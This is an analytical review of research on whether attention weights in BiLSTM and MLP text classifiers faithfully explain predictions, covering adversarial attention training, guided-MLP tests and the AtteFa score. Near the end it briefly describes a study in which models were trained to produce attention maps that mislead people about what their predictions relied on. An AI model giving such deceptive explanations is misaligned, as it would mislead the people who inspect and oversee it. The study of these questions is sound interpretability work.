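| Anemia | 0.576 / 0.030 / 0.938 | 0.693 / 0.086 / 0.872 | 0.899 |
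| SST | 0.623 / 0.038 / 0.815 | 0.624 / 0.036 / 0.821 | 0.822 |
| IMDb | 0.615 / 0.022 / 0.905 | 0.691 / 0.039 / 0.885 | 0.879 |

On IMDb, the average JSD reaches 0.615 with a TVD of 0.022 and practically no loss of F1. Even when its attention has almost no overlap with the base model's, the adversary has an F1 of 0.885, slightly above the uniform baseline. A model can evidently distribute attention over a film review in many ways and still classify it well.

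On Diabetes, a similar JSD of 0.646 reduces F1 to 0.690, below the uniform baseline. The average TVD of 0.051 understates how much predictions change in positive cases, because about 80% of the test texts are negative. If the TVD were 0.01 in the negative cases, it would have to average about 0.22 in the positive ones for the overall average to reach 0.051. When Wiegreffe and Pinter plot the two classes separately, the curve for positive Diabetes cases is nearly concave, unlike any of the others. They had expected adversarial attention to be hardest to find here.

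This result is stronger evidence than the earlier failures to manipulate positive Diabetes cases. Jain and Wallace's search had to use the base model's hidden states, so it could have failed simply because those states contained little evidence outside the words with the most attention. The adversary could have learned to put the evidence in the hidden states of other words. It did so to some extent, since it reached a JSD of 0.409 with no loss of F1, but it did not learn to shift nearly all the attention weight.

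On SST, the average JSD jumps from 0.150 to 0.514 when λ increases by only 1%, from 0.00052 to 0.000525, while the TVD stays at 0.036. The KL term probably contributes to this jump because each additional shift away from the base weights adds more reward than the last. With base weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two words, shifting the first tenth of the total weight from the heavier word to the other raises KL by 0.04, while shifting the last tenth raises it by 0.54.

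But the exact position of the jump means little. At λ = 0.000535, the JSD is back down to 0.420, and on IMDb it falls from 0.202 to 0.141 when λ rises from 0.0004 to 0.0005. The appendix gives only one result for each setting, so we can't tell how much a second run would differ.

On SST, the JSD stays between 0.62 and 0.65 as λ, the weight on the attention term in the loss, rises from 0.001 to 1. That is probably close to the limit for such short sentences, in which the base model has to give at least some words substantial weight. F1 is still 0.819 at λ = 1. Once the attention has moved about as far as it can, matching the predictions is the main way left to reduce the loss, and the two goals hardly conflict on this dataset. The uniform baseline lies below the SST curve, so its predictions are closer to the base model's than those of trained adversaries with similarly distant attention.

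On SST, models trained with different seeds learn similar attention, but an adversarial model can attend to very different words and still predict almost as well. The seed control shows what attention ordinary training tends to produce, but not whether good predictions require it.

### Did the per-instance search exaggerate?

Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that the convex shape of most curves supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But Jain and Wallace's per-instance adversaries lie well below the curves, with more distant attention for a smaller change in the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the impression these adversaries give "a considerable exaggeration". In their plain-language account, they say that alternative attention weights exist but are "not necessarily as prevalent as others have claimed".

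Only part of the gap between the two kinds of adversary comes from requiring one model to produce all the weights. Jain and Wallace optimized their weights directly on each test text and could check that the prediction stayed within 0.01 of the original. The trained adversary has to generalize from the training texts to the test texts. On SST, its TVD is 0.032 even at λ = 0, so it would exceed Jain and Wallace's limit without any change in attention. Most of the vertical distance between the per-instance adversaries and the SST curve is therefore error in reproducing the original model's predictions.

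The charge of exaggeration is more convincing for Diabetes and Anemia, where the TVD rises from about 0.01 at λ = 0 to 0.069 and 0.086 at the maximum JSD. The increase from distant attention is therefore several times the copying error. IMDb falls in between, with a rise from 0.011 to 0.039.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also illustrate the gap with heatmaps for a positive IMDb text, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The base model and both adversaries give it a probability above 0.998 of being positive. Jain and Wallace's method puts all the attention weight on a single word, apparently one that was available by chance. The trained adversary's weights remain closer to the base model's, and several words keep a weight above 0.1. According to the caption, the example shows how difficult it is in practice to learn a distant adversary that is consistent across the training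 set.

One heatmap is weak evidence for this, because it shows what one trained adversary did with one text. Wiegreffe and Pinter do not say which λ they used, and a larger one could have moved the weights much further. Their appendix includes an IMDb adversary with an average JSD of 0.691, practically the maximum, and an F1 of 0.888. Its attention must have been almost entirely on words that the base model ignored.

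The single highlighted word is also expected from a per-instance search, whose most distant solutions always fall on one or two words. A trained attention mechanism has no similar reason to put all its weight on one word in every text. The difference between the heatmaps therefore partly reflects the two optimization methods, and the more even heatmap is not a sign that the trained adversary has found a better explanation.

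### What a successful adversary proves

The adversarial models for IMDb and SST show that a BiLSTM with attention can perform as well as the base model while attending to mostly different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that this "should provide pause" to researchers who use attention to find the one true, faithful explanation of how a model connects its input to its output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter present their protocol as a way to show whether an alternative explanation can exist for a given dataset and architecture. Training can show that one exists, but a failed search does not prove that none does. The near-concave curve for positive Diabetes cases shows only that training with this loss and these settings did not find a very different attention distribution that kept the predictions nearly the same. Under the Model Assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an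 explanation method would count as faithful if every possible model that perfectly mimicked the decisions also gave the same explanations, a condition that no finite number of training runs can confirm.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) also supports the objection that models with the same predictions may reason differently. It warns against blaming an explanation method for changes in its explanations that may come from the model's reasoning. It argues that identical predictions only weakly constrain that reasoning, because a deep model reduces a complicated calculation to a small number of classes. The warning concerns attacks that alter the input text, but it applies at least as much to a second model with its own parameters.

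There is some evidence that the adversaries work differently internally. Meister and colleagues found that an adversary that inherited all of a trained model's parameters lost a lot of accuracy, while one trained from scratch reached a high JSD without such a loss. They infer from this contrast that information probably moves between hidden states.

The trained adversary is therefore better evidence about the task than about one model's prediction. An IMDb heatmap doesn't show which words a good sentiment classifier has to attend to, since other classifiers with equal F1 attend to different words.

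### Limits of the 2019 experiment

All of these results come from binary classifiers with a single-layer BiLSTM and additive attention. This setup makes the adversarial model's task easier, because binary classification only requires it to reproduce one number per text and the BiLSTM can move information between positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also report all their results on the test set and use it for some of their choices. For SST, they trained each adversary for 80 passes through the training data and kept the version with the lowest test loss. They also used test F1 to select the best models above a JSD of 0.4. This tends to make the adversaries look slightly better than they would on new texts. SST has 1,725 test sentences, so chance can shift F1 by about 0.01, and the selected adversary's deficit of 0.008 is not meaningful. The small gains on Anemia and IMDb are not meaningful either.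 The main contrast does not depend on the selection, because the appendix lists every setting and Diabetes loses far more F1 than IMDb at a similar JSD.

Wiegreffe and Pinter left for future work the question of whether several adversaries could all differ from one another as well as from the base model. They also suggested extending the experiment to question answering and natural language inference. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports trying this, but the training did not produce different attention distributions for either task. This fits the earlier finding that predictions in these tasks are much more sensitive to the attention weights, though an unsuitable λ could also make the training fail.

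## Testing frozen attention weights in a simpler network

On IMDb and SST, F1 is no higher with the base model's attention than with an adversary's. To look for another difference, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from each LSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They argue that if the adversary's weights are a genuine alternative to the base model's, both sets should help this network equally.

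### A network that sees one word at a time

The simpler network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It has no memory, so it cannot carry information from one position to another. A layer with learned parameters W and b processes each embedding e_t separately:

g_t = tanh(We_t + b)

The output layer receives the weighted average of these vectors, but the attention weights α_t come from outside the network:

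z = θ · Σ_t α_t g_t + c = Σ_t α_t u_t + c, where u_t = θ · g_t

The logit z is the attention-weighted average of the token scores u_t, plus a constant, as in the LSTM classifier. But g_t now depends only on the word, so "film" has the same token score in every review.

Wiegreffe and Pinter call the imposed weights "guides". A guide gives each text the same fixed weights in training and testing. Each guide has its own MLP, which can learn the token scores that work best with those weights. The guides are uniform weights, the base LSTM's weights and the adversarial LSTM's weights. For comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter also train an MLP that learns its own attention weights, which is the same model as Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder.

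Suppose an MLP has learned token scores of −4 for "tedious", −3 for "overlong" and 0 for "film", a word that is about as common in good reviews as in bad ones. The three guides would then give these predictions for "tedious overlong film":

| Guide | Weights | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −2.33 | 0.088 |
| Base LSTM | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −3.4 | 0.032 |
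| Adversary | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | −0.35 | 0.413 |

With the adversary's guide, the MLP could partly make up for the low weight on "tedious" by learning a more extreme score for the word. That would not work if the weight were close to zero or varied erratically between texts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter call this setting "clean" because the trained parts of the MLP have no access to neighboring words. They consider attention weights from an LSTM helpful and consistent if the weights work well in this setting, and say this fulfills "a certain sense of explainability". In their conference talk, working out of context is one requirement for attention to be a faithful explanation.

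### F1 with each guide

| Attention weights in the MLP | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the base LSTM's weights work better than those the MLP learns, which work better than uniform weights. The benefit is largest on Diabetes. If an average summary of 1,858 tokens contains ten words that indicate the disease, uniform attention gives those words a combined weight of only about 0.5%, and the rest of the text easily outweighs them. On SST, the three scores lie within 0.012 of each other. Their order may be due to chance, which can shift F1 by about 0.01 on that test set, and Wiegreffe and Pinter give only one score for each setting.

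With the base LSTM's weights, the MLP nearly matches the complete LSTM classifier. It trails by 0.022 on Diabetes and by 0.007 on both Anemia and SST, and leads by 0.003 on IMDb. It also outperforms the LSTM with uniform attention on every dataset, though by only 0.002 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the attention module matters more than the word-level architecture. But the MLP's weights came from an LSTM, so both models in this comparison depend on one. It is fairer to compare the uniform LSTM with the MLP that learned its own weights, and those two perform about equally. The MLP leads by 0.021 on Anemia and 0.009 on IMDb, and trails by 0.007 on Diabetes and 0.005 on SST.

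The adversarial weights do much worse than uniform weights on SST and IMDb, better than uniform weights on Diabetes, and as well as the base LSTM's weights on Anemia. Their F1 is 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDb, while labeling every text positive would give about 0.67 on both. The SST score is still not necessarily worse than chance, because random guessing would give about 0.5. If the MLP predicted both classes equally often, these scores would correspond to an accuracy of about 59% on SST and 70% on IMDb.

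The adversarial guides all come from models with λ = 0.001, whose attention is further from the base model's than that of the best-performing adversaries. On IMDb, for example, the average JSD is 0.615 instead of 0.405. If two distributions agree exactly on part of their weight and don't overlap on the rest, they share 42% of their weight at a JSD of 0.405 and 11% at 0.615. Wiegreffe and Pinter do not report how adversaries closer to the base model perform as guides. Those adversaries' weights would probably work better, since more of the weight would still be on the words the base model attends to.

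The choice of λ matters most on Diabetes. The adversary classifies poorly on that dataset even with its own hidden states, which may partly explain why the simpler network performs poorly with the adversary's weights. Poor classification by the adversary cannot explain the result on SST and IMDb, where the adversaries classify well.

The adversary probably does better than uniform weights on Diabetes because uniform attention gives so little weight to the important words. An average JSD of 0.646 still allows an overlap of about 7% with the base model's attention. If that 7% fell on the ten words in the example, they would have about 13 times as much weight as under uniform attention.

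### The Anemia exception

Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia result to the distribution of the data. They say the dataset is heavily skewed toward positive examples, and that positive texts in detection tasks like this one tend to contain only a few telling words. This makes it hard for an adversary to replace the base model's attention. With λ = 0.001, the adversary's average JSD is about 0.58 on Anemia but above 0.61 on the other datasets, so its weights remain more similar to the base model's and more useful to the MLP.

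The similarity could matter even though the difference in JSD looks small. By the same calculation as before, a JSD of 0.576 allows an overlap of 17%. In a summary of 2,188 tokens, that could be enough if it falls on the few words that distinguish chronic from acute anemia. But this argument about distinguishing words should apply at least as well to Diabetes, where λ = 0.001 did push the attention further away and F1 fell considerably. The skew is also moderate, with 64% positive texts, though it does make a high F1 easier to reach, since labeling every Anemia text positive would already give 0.777.

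A discharge summary may instead mention a chronic condition in several places. The adversary could then have shifted attention weight to other good evidence, which would help the MLP just as much. Inspecting the words with the most weight would show which explanation is right.

In either case, the Anemia adversary passes Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, which is that truly alternative distributions should be as useful as the base model's. The adversary's weights are as useful, despite a JSD at 83% of the maximum. The Anemia result in their own table contradicts the claim in their conclusion that what trained attention learns "cannot be easily 'hacked' adversarially".

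### Right about hidden states, useless over words

Wiegreffe and Pinter infer from the other three datasets that adversarial attention deprives the model of "some form of understanding" of the data. Chaszczewicz (2023) writes more cautiously in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the adversarial weights seemed to encode less information. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that the alternative distributions "perform poorly", which suggests that attention in recurrent networks learns something useful.

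The distributions perform poorly only in the MLP, though. The SST and IMDb adversaries classify well with the same weights, so they still have the information they need. In the earlier example of an adversary for "tedious overlong film", the encoder moved the evidence from "tedious" and "overlong" into the hidden state at "film". A weight of 0.9 on "film" then correctly shows where the output layer gets most of its information. The MLP applies the same weight to the word "film" without that added evidence, and its prediction is close to even.

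Like *Staying True to Your Word*, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, warn that a weight on a hidden state may not describe a single word. They prefer saliency methods, such as multiplying a word's embedding by its gradient, which typically follow the computation from the words to the output. Neither paper applies the warning to the guided MLP, but the objection follows from the test's design, which removes the encoder that gave the adversary's weights their meaning.

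The adversary's training also makes a low score likely, because its loss rewards attending to words that the base model ignores. If the base model attends to the individually most informative words, an adversary whose attention is far from the base model's has to attend to less informative ones. Uniform attention at least gives the informative words an average share, whereas the adversary may give them almost nothing, which would explain why it does worse than uniform attention on SST and IMDb. The last row of the table therefore mainly confirms that the base model's attention falls on useful words and that good substitutes are scarce, and it is not independent evidence for that attention.

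Leave-one-out could test whether information has moved between positions. The adversarial LSTM gave "tedious" an attention weight of only 0.05. If removing the word still changes the LSTM's prediction a lot, it used the word through another position's hidden state. If the prediction hardly changes, the LSTM may have used different evidence.

### Context inside the weights

The base LSTM's high scores have a similar problem. The LSTM computes its weights from hidden states, so a weight can depend on any part of the text. For example, the LSTM may give "good" less weight when "not" comes before it, a pattern the MLP cannot detect. The MLP then benefits from context through the weights.

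In an extreme case, an LSTM could put all its attention weight on a comma when it classifies a review as positive and on a full stop when it classifies one as negative. The MLP would learn a positive score for commas and a negative score for full stops, and so reproduce the LSTM's prediction on every review that contains both. It would do almost as well as the LSTM, even though the heatmaps would highlight only punctuation. There is no evidence that ordinary training produces such a code, but a high F1 in the guided MLP does not rule out weaker forms of it.

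The MLP's own attention mechanism cannot pass on context in this way because it computes each attention score from the word alone. The ratio between the weights of "good" and "film" is therefore the same in every review that contains both. That ratio can change from one review to the next when the weights come from the LSTM.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude from the MLP's success that the weights "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models*, Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2022) instead interpret the experiment as a test of whether the weights bring contextual information into a network that has none. On their interpretation, the test should find contextual information passing through the weights, even though this would look like a leak in a test of word importance.

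To separate the two interpretations, one could average the attention scores that the LSTM gives each word over all the training texts, then guide the MLP with weights computed from these averages. The weights would reflect each word's average importance to the LSTM but not its context in a particular text. If the MLP did as well with them as with the original weights, its success would come from word importance that is stable across texts. If its F1 fell to the level it reaches with attention it has learned itself, the advantage of the LSTM's weights, which is 0.054 on Diabetes, would come from context.

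Rizzo and colleagues also criticize earlier tests of this kind for using a single division into training and test data. They repeated their own on four divisions and tested the differences for statistical significance. They also object to comparing accuracy alone, since two sets of weights may perform similarly only because the weights are similar. This matters for SST in Wiegreffe and Pinter's table, where the MLP scores 0.817 with its own weights and 0.824 with the LSTM's. Without knowing how much the two sets differ, one cannot tell whether the MLP is insensitive to the weights or has learned nearly the same ones.

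Rizzo and colleagues applied the guided test to video, in a task where the network estimates the color of the light in the last frame of a sequence so that a camera can correct for it. They compared ordinary attention with "confidence", which the network learns as an additional channel of its image features. Using this test and the comparison with uniform weights, they found that confidence was faithful but attention was not. The result provides little evidence about the 2019 models, because the task and networks are very different from text classification with an LSTM, but it shows that attention can fail the guided test.

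### Faithfulness or usefulness?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper says the test measures the "model-agnostic usefulness" of attention weights, although the talk lists the ability to work out of context as a requirement for faithful explanation. The talk itself recommends guides for judging "token-output correlation". Both phrases describe how informative words are for a task, whereas a faithful explanation must describe one particular model.

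Attention weights can be useful to the MLP without faithfully explaining the LSTM's predictions. Suppose people underlined the words that reveal each review's sentiment, and the MLP used weights divided equally among those words. It would probably do very well, but the underlining would not explain any model's prediction. An LSTM's weights could be useful in the same way. In Text A, the invented four-word text, most of the attention is on the last word. If that word were an excellent clue to the sentiment, the weights could guide the MLP very well. But the LSTM's prediction would be almost the same with any other weights, because the token scores are nearly equal.

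*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) used a different kind of experiment and found a related gap between sensible and faithful attention. On the MPQA dataset, people judged a sentiment model's trained attention weights sensible 93.3% of the time. But finding the word that most influenced the prediction took about 17 attempts and covered 69% of the attention weight, which was worse than a random baseline. Weights that people find sensible would probably do well in a guided MLP too, though the paper did not test this.

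A faithful heatmap can also be a poor guide. If a poor classifier relies on irrelevant words, a faithful heatmap should highlight exactly those words. The guided MLP test cannot reveal such a case because it does not involve changing the LSTM and observing the effect on its prediction. Grimsley and colleagues require that kind of evidence for a causal explanation, although they doubt that anyone can obtain it for attention.

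The test is more convincing as a reply to Jain and Wallace's claim that alternative weights are equally plausible explanations. They compared weights only by the model's output. The guided MLP shows a difference that this comparison misses, because on SST and IMDb the base model's weights pick out words that are informative by themselves, while the adversary's mostly do not. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) similarly treats Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries as a criticism of Jain and Wallace's method, not as a measure of faithfulness.

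If a weight of 0.9 on "film" makes sense only because the encoder has moved the evidence there, that is also a real defect for people who read heatmaps word by word. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Pruthi and colleagues in which models learned to give certain words little attention while still demonstrably relying on them. A guided MLP with those weights would have to make its predictions largely without those words. If its F1 dropped well below the original model's, that would be a good reason to distrust the heatmap.

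## What later trained adversaries found

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training produces a curve for each dataset, with one point for every value of λ, which makes models hard to compare. Amini and Kosseim wanted a single number from a single training run. They also trained adversaries for a word-level MLP with its own attention mechanism, which lets readers see how much an adversary depends on an encoder that mixes information from different words.

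### A score from one training run

Amini and Kosseim replace the unbounded KL term in the original loss with JSD and divide each term by its maximum:

L = TVD/0.5 − JSD/0.693

Both terms now lie between 0 and 1, and there is no λ to choose. After training, the same two quantities, averaged over the test texts, give a score called AtteFa, short for attention faithfulness:

AtteFa = min((TVD/0.5) / (JSD/0.693), 1)

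On IMDb with an LSTM, for example, the average TVD was 0.038 and the average JSD was 0.691. Scaled, these are 0.076 and 0.997, which gives an AtteFa of about 0.08. The adversary's attention had almost no overlap with the base model's, yet the predictions moved by less than a tenth of the maximum possible distance. Amini and Kosseim interpret such a low score as a sign that the attention is unfaithful.

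Amini and Kosseim's loss has no λ, but it still sets how much differences in attention count relative to predictions. They describe it as equivalent to setting λ to 1, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's selected adversaries all had λ values below 0.001. The new loss therefore gives much more weight to making attention different, and nearly all the resulting models have a JSD close to the maximum.

### Texts with one informative word or many

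Amini and Kosseim expected attention to be more faithful when fewer words carry the evidence, because an adversary then has fewer good alternatives. To test this, they generated sentiment texts of 50 to 100 tokens. Each contained a fixed number or share of positive or negative words, with the word "something" filling the remaining positions. They trained on 8,000 of these texts and tested on 1,000. They also used the six real datasets. The table gives averages over nine random seeds, with the base model's F1 in brackets.

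| Texts | LSTM: AtteFa | LSTM: adversary's F1 (base) | MLP: AtteFa | MLP: adversary's F1 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentiment word | 0.03 | 0.947 (0.974) | 0.82 | 0.221 (0.975) |
| 2 sentiment words | 0.03 | 0.977 (0.988) | 0.51 | 0.221 (0.989) |
| 10 sentiment words | 0.00 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.50 | 0.147 (0.999) |
| 25% sentiment words | 0.00 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.27 | 0.465 (1.000) |
| 75% sentiment words | 0.00 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.00 | 0.999 (1.000) |
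| SST | 0.08 | 0.823 (0.830) | 0.36 | 0.605 (0.816) |
| IMDb | 0.08 | 0.889 (0.908) | 0.38 | 0.158 (0.882) |
| AG News | 0.01 | 0.958 (0.959) | 0.36 | 0.610 (0.956) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.09 | 0.865 (0.935) | 0.44 | 0.340 (0.878) |
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 0.729 (0.733) | 0.29 | 0.134 (0.665) |
| Anemia | 0.12 | 0.901 (0.935) | 0.19 | 0.832 (0.915) |

The scores are higher with the MLP than with the LSTM on all the real datasets. Amini and Kosseim explain the difference using the example of a classifier that decides whether a text is about sports or fruit. In "football is life", only "football" is informative. An MLP computes each word's vector from that word alone, so the evidence stays at "football" and the attention has to go there. An LSTM can carry the evidence into the hidden state at "is" and attend to that position instead.

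Their text says that the MLP's TVD is lower than the LSTM's, but their results show that it is higher on every real dataset. On IMDb, the TVD is 0.190 for the MLP and 0.038 for the LSTM. Since the JSDs are similar, only a higher TVD could produce the MLP's higher score.

The LSTM's result is especially clear on texts with one sentiment word, where only one position in 50 to 100 has any evidence. The adversary moved its attention elsewhere, with a JSD of 0.693, but its F1 was still 0.947. The LSTM must have carried the evidence to other positions, because the word "something" has no sentiment of its own.

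Meister and colleagues' adversaries also needed a flexible encoder. With a trained BiLSTM's parameters frozen, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76 on IMDb, from 0.82 to 0.76 on SST and from 0.91 to 0.78 on 20 Newsgroups. Newly trained BiLSTMs with a similar JSD matched the original accuracy on all three datasets.

### Adversaries that give up on the task

The MLP adversaries mostly fail as classifiers. On texts with one, two, five or ten sentiment words, all nine runs ended with an F1 of either 0 or 0.662, about what a model gets by always answering "negative" or always answering "positive". This happens because the MLP computes the same vector for every "something" in the texts. An adversary that ignores the sentiment words therefore sends the same average to the output layer for every text and can give only one answer.

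The score of such an adversary is also a practical upper limit. If the classes are balanced and the base model is right and fully confident, a constant answer agrees with it on half the texts and has the maximum TVD of 0.5 on the other half. The average TVD is then 0.25, which gives an AtteFa of 0.5 if the attention is completely different. The MLP's scores for two, five and ten sentiment words are all between 0.50 and 0.51. To reach 1 with completely different attention, an adversary would have to contradict the base model on every text, which the loss discourages.

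The score of 0.82 for one sentiment word is above this ceiling because the attention moved less. The TVD is slightly lower than for two words (0.231 instead of 0.246), but the JSD is only 0.393. The base model must have given "something" a fair amount of attention, which limited how far an adversary could move the attention. (If the sentiment word had the same weight in every text, that weight would be about 0.77.) Amini and Kosseim suggest that the score falls short of 1 partly because the base model did not focus enough on the informative words. But better focus would have allowed a larger JSD and lowered the score toward 0.5. The drop from 0.82 to 0.51 is therefore poor evidence that a second informative word makes attention less faithful.

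F1 depends heavily on which answer a failed model favors, so the IMDb adversary, with an F1 of 0.158, and the SST adversary, with 0.605, may be closer in quality than they appear. Their TVDs are similar, at 0.190 and 0.173, and correspond to average probability shifts of 38 and 35 percentage points.

### Can one trade-off rule out a good adversary?

A high AtteFa would be strong evidence for attention if it meant that no model could predict as well with very different attention weights. Training with one fixed loss can't establish that, because a bad classifier may have a lower loss than a good one.

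The IMDb figures for the MLP show how this happens. The average adversary has a loss of 0.380 − 0.994 = −0.614. Another MLP that copied every prediction exactly and had a JSD of 0.41 from the base model's attention would have a worse loss, −0.59. Wiegreffe and Pinter selected their best adversaries from those with a JSD above 0.4, so they would have counted this model as a success, but by Amini and Kosseim's training loss it would have ranked below one with an F1 of 0.158. It is unknown whether such an MLP exists. The obvious way to look for one is to try a range of smaller weights on the attention term.

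Training can also miss a good adversary even when that adversary has a lower loss. On texts with 25% sentiment words, four of the nine MLP runs found adversaries with an F1 of 1.000 and a JSD of about 0.69. The other five ended with an F1 below 0.1 at nearly the same JSD. AtteFa was at most 0.004 in the successful runs and between 0.47 and 0.50 in the failures, so the published average of 0.27 is far from the values in both groups. Someone who ran only one failing seed would have concluded that the attention was fairly faithful, although a nearly perfect adversary existed.

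The AtteFa score depends on the trade-off weight λ even when the dataset and architecture stay the same. For Wiegreffe and Pinter's IMDb results, the formula gives 0.35 for the model with λ = 0, 0.05 for their selected adversary and 0.08 for the model with λ = 0.01. The first value is high only because the loss did not reward different attention, so the JSD in the denominator is tiny.

Low scores are more informative than high ones because a low score comes with an actual adversary. The LSTM result on Diabetes matters most here. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary with a JSD of 0.693 had an F1 of 0.643, compared with 0.775 for their base model. Amini and Kosseim's nine adversaries reached the same JSD with an average F1 of 0.729, compared with 0.733 for their base model, and none fell below 0.723. A model with very different attention can therefore perform about as well as the base model, even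 on the dataset where this had seemed hardest.

Amini and Kosseim attribute the contrast mainly to their weaker base model, which may be easier to imitate. The bounded loss may also have helped, because JSD reaches its maximum once the two distributions no longer overlap, so further training can focus on the predictions. Training both kinds of adversary against the same base model would separate these explanations.

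### Keeping hidden states close to their words

If an LSTM adversary succeeds by moving evidence between positions, restricting that movement should make it succeed less. Martin Tutek and Jan Šnajder tried this in *Staying True to Your Word* (2020). They suspected that training a classifier only on labels doesn't encourage it to preserve each word in that word's own hidden state, and they compared several ways to encourage this.

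The simplest is to append the word's embedding to its hidden state. A second method, which they call tying, adds a penalty for the distance between the two:

penalty = (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here e_t is the embedding and δ sets the strength of the penalty. A third method also hides 15% of the words, usually behind a placeholder, and trains the encoder to predict them from the hidden states at their positions. The table shows F1 in percent with additive attention, averaged over five runs, and the change in F1 when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the trained weights or made them uniform.

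| Model | SST: F1 | Shuffled | Uniform | IMDb: F1 | Shuffled | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 84.2 | −5.0 | −2.8 | 88.3 | −13.4 | −10.0 |
| Embedding appended | 83.7 | −4.7 | −1.9 | 88.3 | −14.0 | −10.2 |
| Tying | 83.5 | −18.0 | −7.0 | 87.1 | −43.3 | −56.2 |
| Masked words | 82.8 | −15.6 | −5.9 | 87.5 | −26.5 | −22.8 |

Tying and the masked-word task make the predictions depend much more on the attention weights, but lower F1 by about one point. With dot-product attention, tying has a similar effect on SST, where shuffling the weights lowers F1 by 20.0 points. The masked-word task doesn't have this effect with dot-product attention, since shuffling lowers F1 by only 5.4 points, slightly less than the 6.5 points for the ordinary model. The benefit of that task therefore depends on the attention mechanism. On Diabetes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to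 0, even in the ordinary BiLSTM.

Tutek and Šnajder also converted each token's score into the probability the model would give if that token had all the attention. In the ordinary SST model, the average probability was 0.71, and in their example the prediction for nearly every word was as confident as the prediction for the whole sentence, and for the same class. Tying lowered the average to 0.59, and the masked-word task lowered it to 0.63, because neutral words stayed closer to 0.5. On AG News, tying lowered the average from 0.89 to 0.62. These measurements support the algebraic explanation that shuffling attention has little effect because the token scores are similar.

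These results do not support the idea that a hidden state only has to preserve its own word. Appending the embedding guarantees this, but it made the predictions noticeably more sensitive on only one of five datasets, 20 Newsgroups. The output layer can ignore the appended embedding and use the rest of the hidden state, where the LSTM may have stored evidence from the whole text. Tying limits how much of this evidence the hidden state can store, since the whole state has to resemble the embedding.

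Tutek and Šnajder then trained adversaries against the ordinary and masked-word models, using JSD in the loss. Apart from one outlier on Diabetes, the same increase in JSD came with a larger change in predictions for the masked-word model than for the ordinary one. They report that the other methods perform comparably, but show curves only for the masked-word method.

They were reluctant to draw conclusions from these curves. They argue that an adversary that has to copy another model's mistakes will tend to exploit the same patterns in the data and so learn similar attention. The attention of Wiegreffe and Pinter's models with λ = 0 stayed close to the base model's, which is consistent with this concern. An adversary trained on the correct labels would be free to make different mistakes, and might find different attention more easily.

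Extra layers seem to have the opposite effect, making the model less sensitive to shuffling. In a preliminary experiment, shuffling lowered the ordinary SST model's score by 5.0 points with one LSTM layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. On IMDb, the drops were 13.4, 3.8 and 1.4 points. More layers give the encoder more opportunity to spread evidence, though Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive. In the three-layer models with tying, shuffling still lowered the score by 13.9 points on SST and 21.3 on IMDb.

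### Do the adversary's weights follow the evidence?

An adversary that moves evidence to new positions should also attend to those positions. Bingyang Wen, K.P. Subbalakshmi and Fan Yang tested something close to this in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They measured how much knowing the hidden states reduces uncertainty about the model's output, a quantity called mutual information.

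They grouped the hidden states from all texts by attention rank, with the most-attended state from each text in the first group, the second-most-attended in the next, and so on. They estimated how much information each group carried about the output, then compared the order by attention with the order by information, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks. For BiLSTMs with additive attention, the average τ was 0.92.

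Wen and colleagues trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss on seven classification datasets. The AG News adversary had a JSD of 0.664, a TVD of 0.009 and an accuracy of 0.96. Attention moved less in others, such as the SST adversary, whose JSD was 0.316. τ was 0.02 to 0.09 lower than in the ordinary models, so the adversaries' attention was still highest where the hidden states carried the most information about the output. This is what one would expect if the evidence had moved with the attention.

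The attention mechanism appears to learn which positions hold the evidence. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention scores and trained only the rest of the model, τ fell by 0.71 on SST and 1.23 on Diabetes, so the BiLSTM did not simply move the evidence to whichever positions had the highest weights.

Because the method groups hidden states from many texts, it cannot show that the most heavily weighted position in any one review was the most informative. It also links the output only to hidden states, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a full explanation would have to link it to the words themselves.

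The paper gives no λ, TVD or JSD for its unsuccessful attempts to train adversaries on question answering (bAbI) and natural language inference (SNLI). Without these figures, the failures are weak evidence that no adversary with very different attention exists for those tasks.

### Other uses of adversarial attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to produce attention maps that misled people about what the predictions relied on.

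Few recent studies seem to train a rival model to copy predictions with different attention. *From Fake Focus to Real Precision* (2025) calls a method of training attention "adversarial", but the method is meant to improve sentiment analysis, so the results are not evidence about whether a different model could make the same predictions.

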